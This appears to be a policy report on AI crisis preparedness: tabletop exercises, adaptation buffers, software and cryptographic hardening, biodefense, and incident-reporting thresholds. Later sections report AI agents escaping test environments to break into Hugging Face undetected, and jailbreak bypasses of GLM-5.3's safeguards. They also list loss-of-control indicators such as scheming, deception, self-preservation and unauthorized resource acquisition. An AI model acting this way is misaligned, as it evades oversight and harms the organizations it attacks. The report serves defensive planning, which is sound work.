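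A facilitator makes the players decide with incomplete information. For example, they may have to choose whether crews should restart the substations now, while the agent may still have access, or wait while the hospitals use up their fuel. If two players each think the decision belongs to the other, a notetaker writes that down. Afterward the organizers list the gaps in a report. A useful report also names someone to fix each gap and sets a date for checking the fix.

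### Why an exercise is not a forecast

The players treat the blackout as if it were happening and don't need to estimate how likely it is. An official who wrote scenarios for Israel's annual national exercise told the anthropologist Limor Samimian-Darash, "This is not a prophecy, it's a decision," according to *Practicing Uncertainty*.

Any particular script is very unlikely to come true. If a story has ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8^10, or about 11%. But details also make a story more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The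 second group gave a higher probability, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. People who spend a day inside a vivid scenario may also overestimate its chance, although the exercise has given them no evidence about it.

Role-playing can, however, help predict what the parties to a conflict will decide. The forecasting researcher Kesten Green gave people disguised descriptions of real conflicts, such as a nurses' pay dispute and a takeover bid. Groups that acted out a conflict reached the same decision as the real parties about 60% of the time. Game theorists and people who guessed were right about 30% of the time, which was hardly better than chance. These conflicts involved a few human parties with fairly clear interests, so the result is more relevant to how governments might treat each other in an AI crisis than to what an AI agent would do.

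### From nuclear strategy to Dark Winter

Herman Kahn wrote scenarios at RAND in the 1950s to think through how a nuclear war might start and end. He had no earlier war between two nuclear powers to study, so he invented sequences of events and asked what each side would do next. In the same decade, his colleagues Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier ran political games in which specialists played governments. One role, called Nature, introduced events that no government controlled, such as a famine or the death of a leader.

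Biodefense advocates adapted the method in Dark Winter, a simulated smallpox attack they staged on June 22 and 23, 2001. Twelve prominent people played the National Security Council in front of more than a hundred observers. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and James Woolsey played the head of the CIA, a post he had once held. Lakoff points out that RAND's political exercises of the 1960s had an enemy team, while in Dark Winter the only opponent was the disease.

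The players met three times. At the first meeting they learned of smallpox cases in Oklahoma City and had 12 million doses of vaccine for the whole country. They had to choose between vaccinating everyone they could and vaccinating only the people around each patient, without knowing how big the attack was. By the second meeting 1.25 million doses were left, and the players were arguing about whether the president could take control of the National Guard from the governors. By the end the vaccine had run out and more than 1,000 people had died. The disease had spread to 25 states and 15 other countries over 13 days of game time, according to the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins.

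The players could not have won, because the designers built the exercise to expose problems that specialists had already identified: a shortage of vaccine, poor information about outbreaks, and a lack of plans for federal and state officials to work together. The designers looked at 34 European outbreaks and used the infection rate from the one in Yugoslavia in 1972. Lakoff reports that they chose this rate, which wasn't the most likely, because it would produce a cascading crisis.

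The designers of Dark Winter, a 2001 smallpox exercise, assumed that each patient infected about ten others. Later that year, Raymond Gani and Steve Leach estimated in *Nature* that the number was four to six. If each patient infects ten others, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection, compared with 125 if each infects five. Yugoslavia had stopped its 1972 outbreak at 175 cases and 35 deaths, using strict quarantine and enough vaccine for most of its population. Dark Winter was decent evidence that senior officials didn't know who had which powers, but its death toll mostly reflected the designers' assumptions.

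The designers also wanted to change policy, so they briefed leaders in Congress and showed a committee a video of the outbreak. The chairman asked his staff how officials had controlled the disease, and learned that they hadn't. Soon after September 11, Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes and asked for a briefing, according to the magazine Pitt Med.

Nunn told Congress that emergency workers would need smallpox vaccine well before any attack. In December 2002 President Bush announced a vaccination program. Rose's *How Did the Smallpox Vaccination Program Come About?* attributes it to persistent advocacy and a growing consensus among health and security experts. The Dark Winter exercise was part of that advocacy, though September 11 and the anthrax letters probably mattered more. Because the exercise assumed an attack, it couldn't help the program's advisers judge whether one was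 likely enough to justify the vaccine's side effects.

### What participants learn

Israel has run its national exercise, Turning Point, every year since 2007. Samimian-Darash spent 15 months watching officials prepare for and run the 2014 and 2015 exercises. The organizers wanted a scenario that was serious but plausible, and one of them complained that the designers of Dark Winter had simply chosen an extreme one. This organizer had set the number of injuries in each region so that some hospitals would cope and others would not.

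The 2015 script contained 24,000 incidents, but the players still surprised the people who wrote it. Two towns evacuated early, so the organizers had to aim the next day's rockets at towns that still had people in them. A hospital director in the north phoned to ask for no more casualties. The players dealt with only one of 55 blackouts. They also treated every event that wasn't a rocket as a cyberattack, which made the planned cyberattacks hard to pick out.

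Participants learned more about their problems than about solutions. At a school that took in evacuees, staff had to find a gluten-free meal and decide where to put a girl with claustrophobia, and one staff member said he was mostly improvising. When the police reported that they had set up a committee on a question of jurisdiction, the head of the exercise said he wanted to know that the question existed and didn't care what the committee concluded.

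Samimian-Darash also describes a drawback of the exercises, which is that each one turned up new problems to rehearse the following year. Over about a decade, the scenarios went from dozens of missiles to thousands, and more ministries set up emergency departments. An emergency planner would call that progress, while a critic might see a country getting used to a permanent emergency. Her fieldwork can't show which view is right, because she did not compare how trained and untrained units performed in real attacks.

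### Exercises about AI

The first US government exercise with industry on AI security incidents took place on June 13, 2024, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) brought more than 50 AI experts from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Virginia for four hours. They worked through a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, a scenario closer to an ordinary hack than to a loss of control over AI. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* reports that they looked for better ways to share information and work together.

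CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise, in which AI companies and infrastructure operators tested a draft playbook for such incidents. Testing the draft was sensible, because a written fix may fail just as the original plan did. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025.

RAND has used much more drastic scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions in which a total of 50 players acted as National Security Council members advising the president. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents were acting on their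 own, spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories.

What the players wanted to do depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favored |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
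| A rogue AI agent | Work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading |

The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help. The players therefore wanted faster ways to identify an attacker, and they looked for steps that would help no matter who was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centers. They also found that they didn't know how to shut down the riskiest machines without shutting down all of them. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications the government would need to coordinate its response. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

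These findings are mostly things players asked for, and the sessions did not test whether having them would have helped. Smith and colleagues suggest that players in future runs might start with some of them, such as a quick way to identify the attacker. Comparing similar groups that played with and without it would be close to a controlled experiment. Also, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and they were spread unevenly across sessions, with just one among the 12 players in one session.

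Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report on ten more sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic, while governments and other groups raced to get similar weapons. The participants gave top priority to better disease surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a natural virus. They also debated whether restricting AI models or focusing on the people likely to misuse them would be more useful.

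Other organizations have run similar exercises. NTI, a security organization that Nunn helped found, gave senior leaders at the 2025 Munich Security Conference a scenario of AI-aided biological misuse (NTI 2025). In IST's *Responding to the Unknown*, players acting as US agencies had to interpret ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI lab. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a full day of AI scenarios that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted in spring 2025.

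Several exercises in 2026 treated AI as a tool or weapon used by people. In April the US Army brought 14 technology executives to the Pentagon to help it adopt AI agents for cyberdefense faster, according to the Army Communications and Outreach Office's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). In July members of Congress discussed how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks, some of them AI-enabled, on American infrastructure, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*.

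Organizers of another Taiwan exercise concluded that Washington should prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services without starting a war (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*). In November, NATO's Crossed Swords exercise in Estonia added AI agents to its training for offensive cyber operations (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*). The Hugging Face break-in that summer differed in that no government or criminal had directed the agents.

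Axios reported on October 9, 2026, that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were also privately planning for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). They thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Their planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to afterward.

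OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios, which are "not treated as inevitable", and Anthropic declined to comment. Axios also reported that many top researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable. Lawmakers who understand AI would probably respond better to a crisis, so this work could have some public benefit. But teaching Congress about AI does little to restore electricity in a crisis, and the companies have an obvious interest in which laws follow.

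### Whether exercises improve performance

Exercises help people learn a plan. Bruno Bartley and colleagues (2006) tested Australian hospital staff before and after a presentation on the hospital's disaster plan and a simulated disaster, and scores improved. The study had no comparison group, so the presentation alone might have raised the scores. In 2017 Elena Skryabina and colleagues reviewed research on health emergency exercises and found that participants generally gained knowledge and confidence, but few of the studies measured how anyone performed in a real emergency.

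Such evidence is hard to get because disasters are rare and varied, and the places that hold the most exercises often also have more money and staff. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, every injured person who reached a hospital alive survived. Boston's hospitals had rehearsed for years, and many doctors credited the drills. But the bombs also exploded close to several major trauma centers, shortly before a shift change, when extra staff were on hand.

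The evidence that exercises find real gaps is much better. In October 2016, about 950 people from Britain's government, health service and local agencies took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were inadequate for a severe pandemic, and listed 22 lessons. Most had not been fully acted on when COVID-19 arrived. The public inquiry into COVID-19 found that officials had set some of this work aside to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

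The US health department ran Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019 with 12 states and many federal agencies. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus home from China, leading to a projected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths. Players disagreed about which federal agency was in charge and found that the country could not quickly make enough protective equipment. A draft report recorded these problems in October 2019, a few months before COVID-19 reached the United States, so officials had little time to fix them. Britain had more than three years after Cygnus, which makes Cygnus stronger evidence that an exercise achieves little without follow-up.

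Lessons can also disappear when people leave. A week before Donald Trump took office in January 2017, several dozen people from the outgoing and incoming administrations rehearsed the response to a pandemic. The incoming team heard that it might face shortages of ventilators and antiviral drugs. Eden blames what followed partly on record staff turnover and on the decision to dismantle the White House unit responsible for pandemics. She also blames the president's distrust of scientists, which an exercise was unlikely to change.

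Simple arithmetic shows why follow-up matters so much. Suppose a plan has ten gaps, an exercise finds eight, and officials fix a quarter of those, or two. If a better exercise found all ten and officials still fixed a quarter, they would fix 2.5 on average. If they instead fixed half of the original eight, they would fix four.

### How the choice of scenario narrows attention

A scenario draws attention to some causes and away from others. The anthropologist Ronald Barrett objects that Dark Winter took its rate of infection from an outbreak in Yugoslavia but ignored who had caught the disease there. They were mainly Kosovan Albanians from marginalized communities with little public health care, which made the outbreak harder to control. Someone who knew that might have concluded that the United States should improve clinics in poor areas, but the players spent much of their time on riots,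 quarantine and the National Guard.

British counterterrorism exercises are supposed to prepare people for the unexpected, but *The myth of preparedness* objects that they start from the premise that another attack is inevitable and specify what players should be doing after 5, 15 and 40 minutes. This criticism is fair if the aim is to imagine new dangers, but a shop manager who needs to get customers out of a burning building is probably better off with a routine.

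AI exercises may focus too much on attackers. Brennen (2026) reports in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 involved no attacker. Her organization, In-Q-Tel, runs a one-hour role-play in which a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos, just as officials need the tool to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. The 95% figure is a good reason to rehearse some accidents, but it doesn't show that attacks are a small part of catastrophic risk, because it predates today's AI agents and counts small failures along with large ones.

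Varying the scenarios is a remedy only if officials act on more than one of them. Turning Point switched to an earthquake and tsunami in 2012 after several years of simulating rocket and other attacks. In the same year as Cygnus, British health officials held a smaller exercise, Alice, on MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus. Alice raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing, but national planning continued to center on influenza.

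Organizers can also hide the cause, as RAND did in the first turn of its exercise, or start an exercise without warning. An unannounced exercise tests whether the night shift knows the plan, which an exercise with two months' notice can't do. But it also disrupts real work, so a hospital can't run one often. If the scenario changes every year, officials can't easily tell whether they are improving unless they time the same few tasks in every exercise, such as finding the person who can order an AI company to cut off an agent.

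## Hardening vital systems before an attack

A utility that finds a weakness during an exercise still has to repair it before an attacker finds it. Some researchers think governments should prioritize this kind of work over restricting AI models. They expect dangerous capabilities to spread from a few developers to everyone, so a defense has to work no matter who has the model.

### The case for resilience first

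The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that policymakers should build resilience and reject nonproliferation. Nonproliferation means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers or banning open-weight models. Many organizations already know how to build capable models, and costs keep falling, so a government enforcing such limits would have to watch more people every year. It would also be relying on one barrier, with little behind it to stop an attack if someone leaked a model's weights or found a much cheaper way to train one.

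Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups. They expect three of them to help however AI develops: protecting institutions such as the free press, building expertise in government and research, and practical defenses such as early warning systems. The remaining group includes open model releases and more competition between developers. They admit that these measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but would cautiously pursue them anyway. Their case for more resilience is stronger than their case against restrictions. Someone who fears superintelligence can accept the first three groups and still want a treaty that limits training.

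*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls for both prevention and preparedness. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. To show how fast costs fall, it reports that the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

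Adaptation can work at three points, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance, defense and remedy. Suppose terrorists want to use AI to attack a power grid. Governments can make an attempt less likely by agreeing to track and prosecute such groups across borders (avoidance). The grid company can use AI to find and patch its own flaws, so that an attempt fails (defense). Hospitals can install backup power, and crews can practice restarting the grid (remedy). If the triggering event is the blackout, only the remedies are preparedness, while avoidance and defense are prevention. Putting resilience first therefore differs from putting preparedness first, because much of the program is prevention that takes place at the power company instead of the AI company.

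### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why restrictions become less workable over time. A rule about the most advanced models at any time covers only a few enormous training runs, but a rule about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, has to cover more and more people as that ability gets cheaper. Toner compares this to an imaginary world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large enough plot of soil. The research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year (*Open-weight models*).

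Defenders can still use the delay between a dangerous capability first appearing and becoming widely available, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer. They know during this time what attackers will soon be able to do, so they can train the staff of power and water companies, build the newest models' abilities into security software, and plan for recovery.

Toner suggests gaining time by modestly delaying the spread of a capability and by getting better at predicting it. She starts the buffer when people can clearly see a capability coming, so better forecasts make it longer. If the buffer instead starts when the capability first appears, better forecasts don't lengthen it, but they help just as much by letting defenders begin work sooner.

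### How long systems stay exposed

Suppose that defenders finish hardening a system H months after a capability first appears, and that the adaptation buffer lasts B months. Anyone with a freely available model can then attack the unfinished system for a period of

max(0, H − B)

months. This is the exposed period. It is never less than zero, because defenders who finish before the buffer ends leave no exposure at all.

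The best public estimates of B come from the gap between open-weight and closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models' overall scores on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, but an attacker can download either. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated for Epoch AI that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

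The table shows the exposed period for some invented hardening times, using 3 months and 6.5 months as the buffers:

| Time hardening takes | Exposed period with a 3-month buffer | Exposed period with a 6.5-month buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0 | 0 |
| 5 months | 2 months | 0 |
| 12 months | 9 months | 5.5 months |
| 36 months | 33 months | 29.5 months |

A longer buffer can remove all of the risk when the repair is quick, but it makes little difference to a utility that needs three years to replace old equipment.

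The calculation treats hardening as if it all finished on one day. In practice some organizations finish much earlier than others, which makes the buffer more valuable. Suppose 1,000 hospitals finish at an even pace over 12 months. The total exposure, counting one unprotected hospital for one month as a hospital-month, is

1,000 × (12 − B)² / 24

Total exposure is 3,375 hospital-months with a 3-month buffer and about 1,260 with a 6.5-month buffer. The longer buffer cuts the exposed period by 39% but total exposure by 63%, because it removes the months when most hospitals are still unprotected.

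All these gaps are rough guides. Raschka's gap was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out, and it grew to 93 because no better open-weight model followed. The shorter figure is closer to the buffer defenders had for that level of ability. *How far behind are open models?* put the gap at 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to public questions. In cyber, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, which narrowed to 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That would make the real buffer longer, but only for defenders to whom those companies gave access to those models.

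### What limiting a release can add

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is the best example so far of a company using the buffer. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, through a program called Project Glasswing, because it could build sophisticated attacks on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Zhipu released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities, about four months later, in August. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Epoch AI also ranked GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight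 model for cyber capabilities.

The restricted release gave the selected defenders a head start. It probably did little to slow Zhipu, though withholding a model can somewhat slow rivals that would otherwise train on its answers. It did not directly help organizations that had no access to Mythos Preview and no staff to install the resulting fixes. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restrictions can gain a few months at most. That is enough time to patch a browser on most computers, but not to rebuild a water company's control system.

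### When attackers gain more than defenders

The case for resilience depends partly on whether defenders benefit from a new capability as much as attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor think automated flaw-finding tends to favor defenders. Their example is the fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have found flaws faster than any person can, and anyone can download one, yet they became mainly a defensive tool. Defenders can inspect their own systems and run the tool before releasing the software.

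Whether that advantage carries over to AI depends on whether both sides find the same flaws. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, and the defender's model and the attacker's each find half of them. If both find the same five, the defender can fix them all and leave the attacker none. If the models find flaws independently, five remain after the defender's fixes, and the chance that the attacker finds at least one is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. So shared blind spots, which weaken layers of AI safeguards, can help defenders here, provided they fix the flaws before an attack. An attacker with a better model may still find others.

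In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while, as the early internet did when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, since many are poorly defended. They also point out that attackers can skip the slow process organizations go through to adopt a new tool.

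Some harms have no good defense. An industrial controller with a flaw that nobody can patch stays exposed until someone replaces it or takes it off the network. Toner doesn't claim that her strategy works for loss of control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. She also warns that a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer in which to prepare for that ability.

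Even when society can adapt to a harm, it can be slow to do so. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring the result. With smoking, carrying out the response took decades, even after most people understood the danger. Hardening also requires decisions by thousands of organizations, while a restriction on AI may take one order to a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor think this partly explains why governments find restrictions tempting and have invested little in resilience.

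### Software flaws

In 2026, AI was finding software flaws much faster than people were fixing them. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that public databases had recorded more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of the flaws in both years, so the number exploited roughly doubled, from about 700 to about 1,400.

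Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that its AI has found. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The true rate may be somewhat higher if maintainers have fixed flaws that the list still shows as open. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). This is probably mostly because Microsoft has more staff and money, while volunteers maintain a lot of widely used software.

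Better tools for finding flaws don't help with that shortage. If AI reports 500 flaws a month to maintainers who can fix 200, the backlog grows by 300 a month, and doubling the reports makes it grow by 800 a month. After a run of critical disclosures that people called "Black October", emergency cyber responders were under strain. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) sees the strain as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now patching, but he expects the surge in flaws to take a long time to level off.

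Mozilla publishes the code for security fixes to its Firefox browser before the update reaches users, and an attacker can work out the original flaw from the change. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could do this on its own for six recent Firefox releases, using about $1,000 of computing each time. Shortening the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it gives attackers less time to use the flaw.

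Attackers are already using AI to work at scale. On November 30 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published the alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), about tools that use AI agents to automate stages of an attack. The agency had responded to numerous incidents involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It found that the tools let attackers hit more organizations faster, but that the attacks still exploit the same kinds of weakness.

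The familiar defenses still apply. To make break-ins less likely, CISA recommends taking systems off the public internet where possible, patching the riskiest flaws first and using logins that a fake website can't steal. It also recommends dividing networks into sections to limit how far an intruder can get.

Small organizations may not manage even the familiar defenses. According to a security executive cited in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), a rural hospital or water utility may have a handful of computer staff and nobody watching for alarms at night. Several of the people Zurier quotes want the government to pay for monitoring that small operators can share. They work for security companies that might win the contracts, but a utility with three technicians probably could not watch its network around the clock without such help.

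### Changing the internet's cryptography

Weak cryptography takes longer to repair than an ordinary flaw, because every system that uses a broken algorithm has to switch to another one. A switch was already under way before AI found any weaknesses, because large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break much of the cryptography that protects the internet. In 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published its first post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand such computers.

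In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some cryptography now in use while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government before the announcement. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms and withholds the methods. It describes no immediate threat to the public and reports that the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks on December 2 to "immediately accelerate" their switch to those standards, and Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch up to the first half of 2027.

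The companies kept their methods secret, which created a buffer that lasts until someone else finds the same weaknesses. An organization that finishes its switch at the end of June 2027, nearly seven months after the announcement, will be exposed for almost four months if the buffer lasts three months, or about two weeks if it lasts six and a half. The buffer may be longer because the models that found the weaknesses are ahead of any public one. But it may be shorter because two companies found weaknesses independently and everyone else now knows that there are weaknesses to find.

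Switching protects only future messages. If the weaknesses affect encryption, an attacker who recorded old messages may eventually be able to read them, and no later hardening can prevent that.

The new algorithms might also have weaknesses. On November 30 Anthropic published four papers by an internal model on lattice cryptography, the branch of mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. One describes a new attack that needs a quantum computer, and the others support the security of some lattice systems. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack doesn't break the US standards, though they expect it to improve. They advised organizations to continue switching to the new algorithms. NIST also remains confident in its standards. An organization can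 hedge by using an old and a new algorithm together, so that an attacker has to break both.

Still, the switch would have been much slower if nobody had prepared for quantum computers. The new standards existed, and some organizations had already listed the places where they used the old algorithms. As with hospital generators, preparing for one threat also helped against another.

### Biological defenses

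An attacker who gets instructions for a pathogen from an AI model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can therefore intervene after the AI has done its part. If the triggering event is the release of the pathogen, only one of the four main defenses prevents it:

| Defense | How it works | Prevents or limits an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Companies that make DNA check customers and refuse suspicious orders | Prevents |
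| Surveillance for new pathogens | Laboratories look for unusual infections in patients or wastewater | Limits |
| Stockpiles | Governments store masks, drugs and vaccines | Limits |
| Fast vaccine production | Factories keep the capacity to make a new vaccine quickly | Limits |

Screening works only if nearly every supplier does it, because an attacker can order from any supplier that doesn't. It may also miss a dangerous sequence that resembles nothing on the screeners' lists. Surveillance is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every week, officials who detect an outbreak three weeks earlier face an eighth as many cases.

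Toner thought the buffer for one biological capability had already begun when OpenAI warned that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The length of that buffer is uncertain, and AISI cautions against applying its cyber estimate to other capabilities. A government can stockpile masks within months, but building factories that can quickly make vaccines takes years, so the government would need to start well before a dangerous capability appears.

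## Warning signs, severity levels and incident reporting

Defenses that take years to build will not all be ready in time, so someone has to notice when an emergency is starting and tell people who can act. This takes four steps. First, an engineer at an AI company might see in the logs that an agent has sent commands to an outside server. Second, she judges whether this is an ordinary bug or something that matters. Third, someone gives it a severity level, which determines how urgently the company treats it. Fourth, a law or company rule requires someone to tell the server's owner or the government.

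The warning gets through only if all four steps work. If each step works 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four work 41% of the time (0.8^4). A strict law that made the last step perfect would raise this only to 51%.

Incident reporting depends on detection, which often failed in 2026. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI did not notice its agents' break-in at Hugging Face until well after the attack was over and the FBI knew about it. Many researchers at frontier companies thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes from test environments might have happened that summer, according to Johnson (2026) in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

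### Where to set the threshold

Imagine a government office that receives 1,000 reports a year about AI agents behaving strangely. Five are real emergencies. The office has one team, which needs two days to investigate a report and works 250 days a year, so it can handle 125 reports. The office can pass reports to the team under a low, middle or high threshold:

| Threshold | Emergencies passed on | False alarms passed on | Share that are real | Days of work |
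|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 of 5 | 199 | 2.5% | 408 |
| Middle | 4 of 5 | 50 | 7.4% | 108 |
| High | 2 of 5 | 10 | 17% | 24 |

The low threshold is less safe than it looks because it produces 204 reports, more than the team can get through in the year. If the team takes them in random order, it will reach about three of the five emergencies, fewer than under the middle threshold. It will also spend most of the year on false alarms, which makes people careless.

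The right threshold depends on how many people are available to respond. Suppose each investigation costs $50,000 and catching an emergency early saves $20 million. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 150 investigations, which cost $7.5 million, and catches one more emergency. The move is worthwhile only if the office hires a second team.

A high threshold also delays the response, because certainty usually comes late. Suppose an agent is copying itself onto rented computers and the number of copies doubles every day. An office that acts at 1,000 copies instead of 10 loses almost a week and has 100 times as many copies to find.

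### Seven signs of a loss of control

Intelligence agencies use a method called indications and warning. Analysts list in advance the things that would signal a threat, called indicators, and then look for documented cases of them, called indications. For an invasion, an indicator might be field hospitals near a border, and an indication would be a photograph of such a hospital.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, applied the method to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. They propose seven indicators:

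| Indicator | What the AI system does |
|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to follow its operator's |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable people, or works with other AI systems to get around human control |
| Deception | Systematically gives people false beliefs, by misstating facts or leaving them out |
| Self-preservation | Acts to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement |
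| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Obtains access, permissions or human help beyond what its operator allowed |
| Goal misgeneralization | Competently pursues a goal that worked in training but fails or does harm in new situations |
| Drift | Gradually stops behaving as its developers intended over repeated rounds of use |

Six warning levels, numbered 0 to 5, describe how far these behaviors have spread. At Level 0, nobody has observed any of them. At Level 1, they appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 3 covers a consistent pattern across different uses. The signs of Level 4 are widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, controls have failed, corrections don't work, and the harm is large-scale.

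Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that all seven indicators had already appeared in some form. Another example of deception therefore adds little information, and the frequency and severity of the behaviors matter more. But the number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. A company that doubles its monitoring may find twice as many incidents even if its models haven't changed. Undercounting is more dangerous, because a model that conceals its behavior well could keep both the incident count and the warning level low.

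The levels also depend on tests being separate from real use. In the summer of 2026, agents that were supposed to be in tests broke into real organizations' computers. Such a case would be Level 1 if classified by its test setting, but its effects fit a higher level.

### When to alert other countries

A warning level describes the general situation, but officials handling a single incident need to know whether to contact anyone. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, developed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An official works through the criteria in sequence, then escalates the incident, alerts other countries to it, or discards it.

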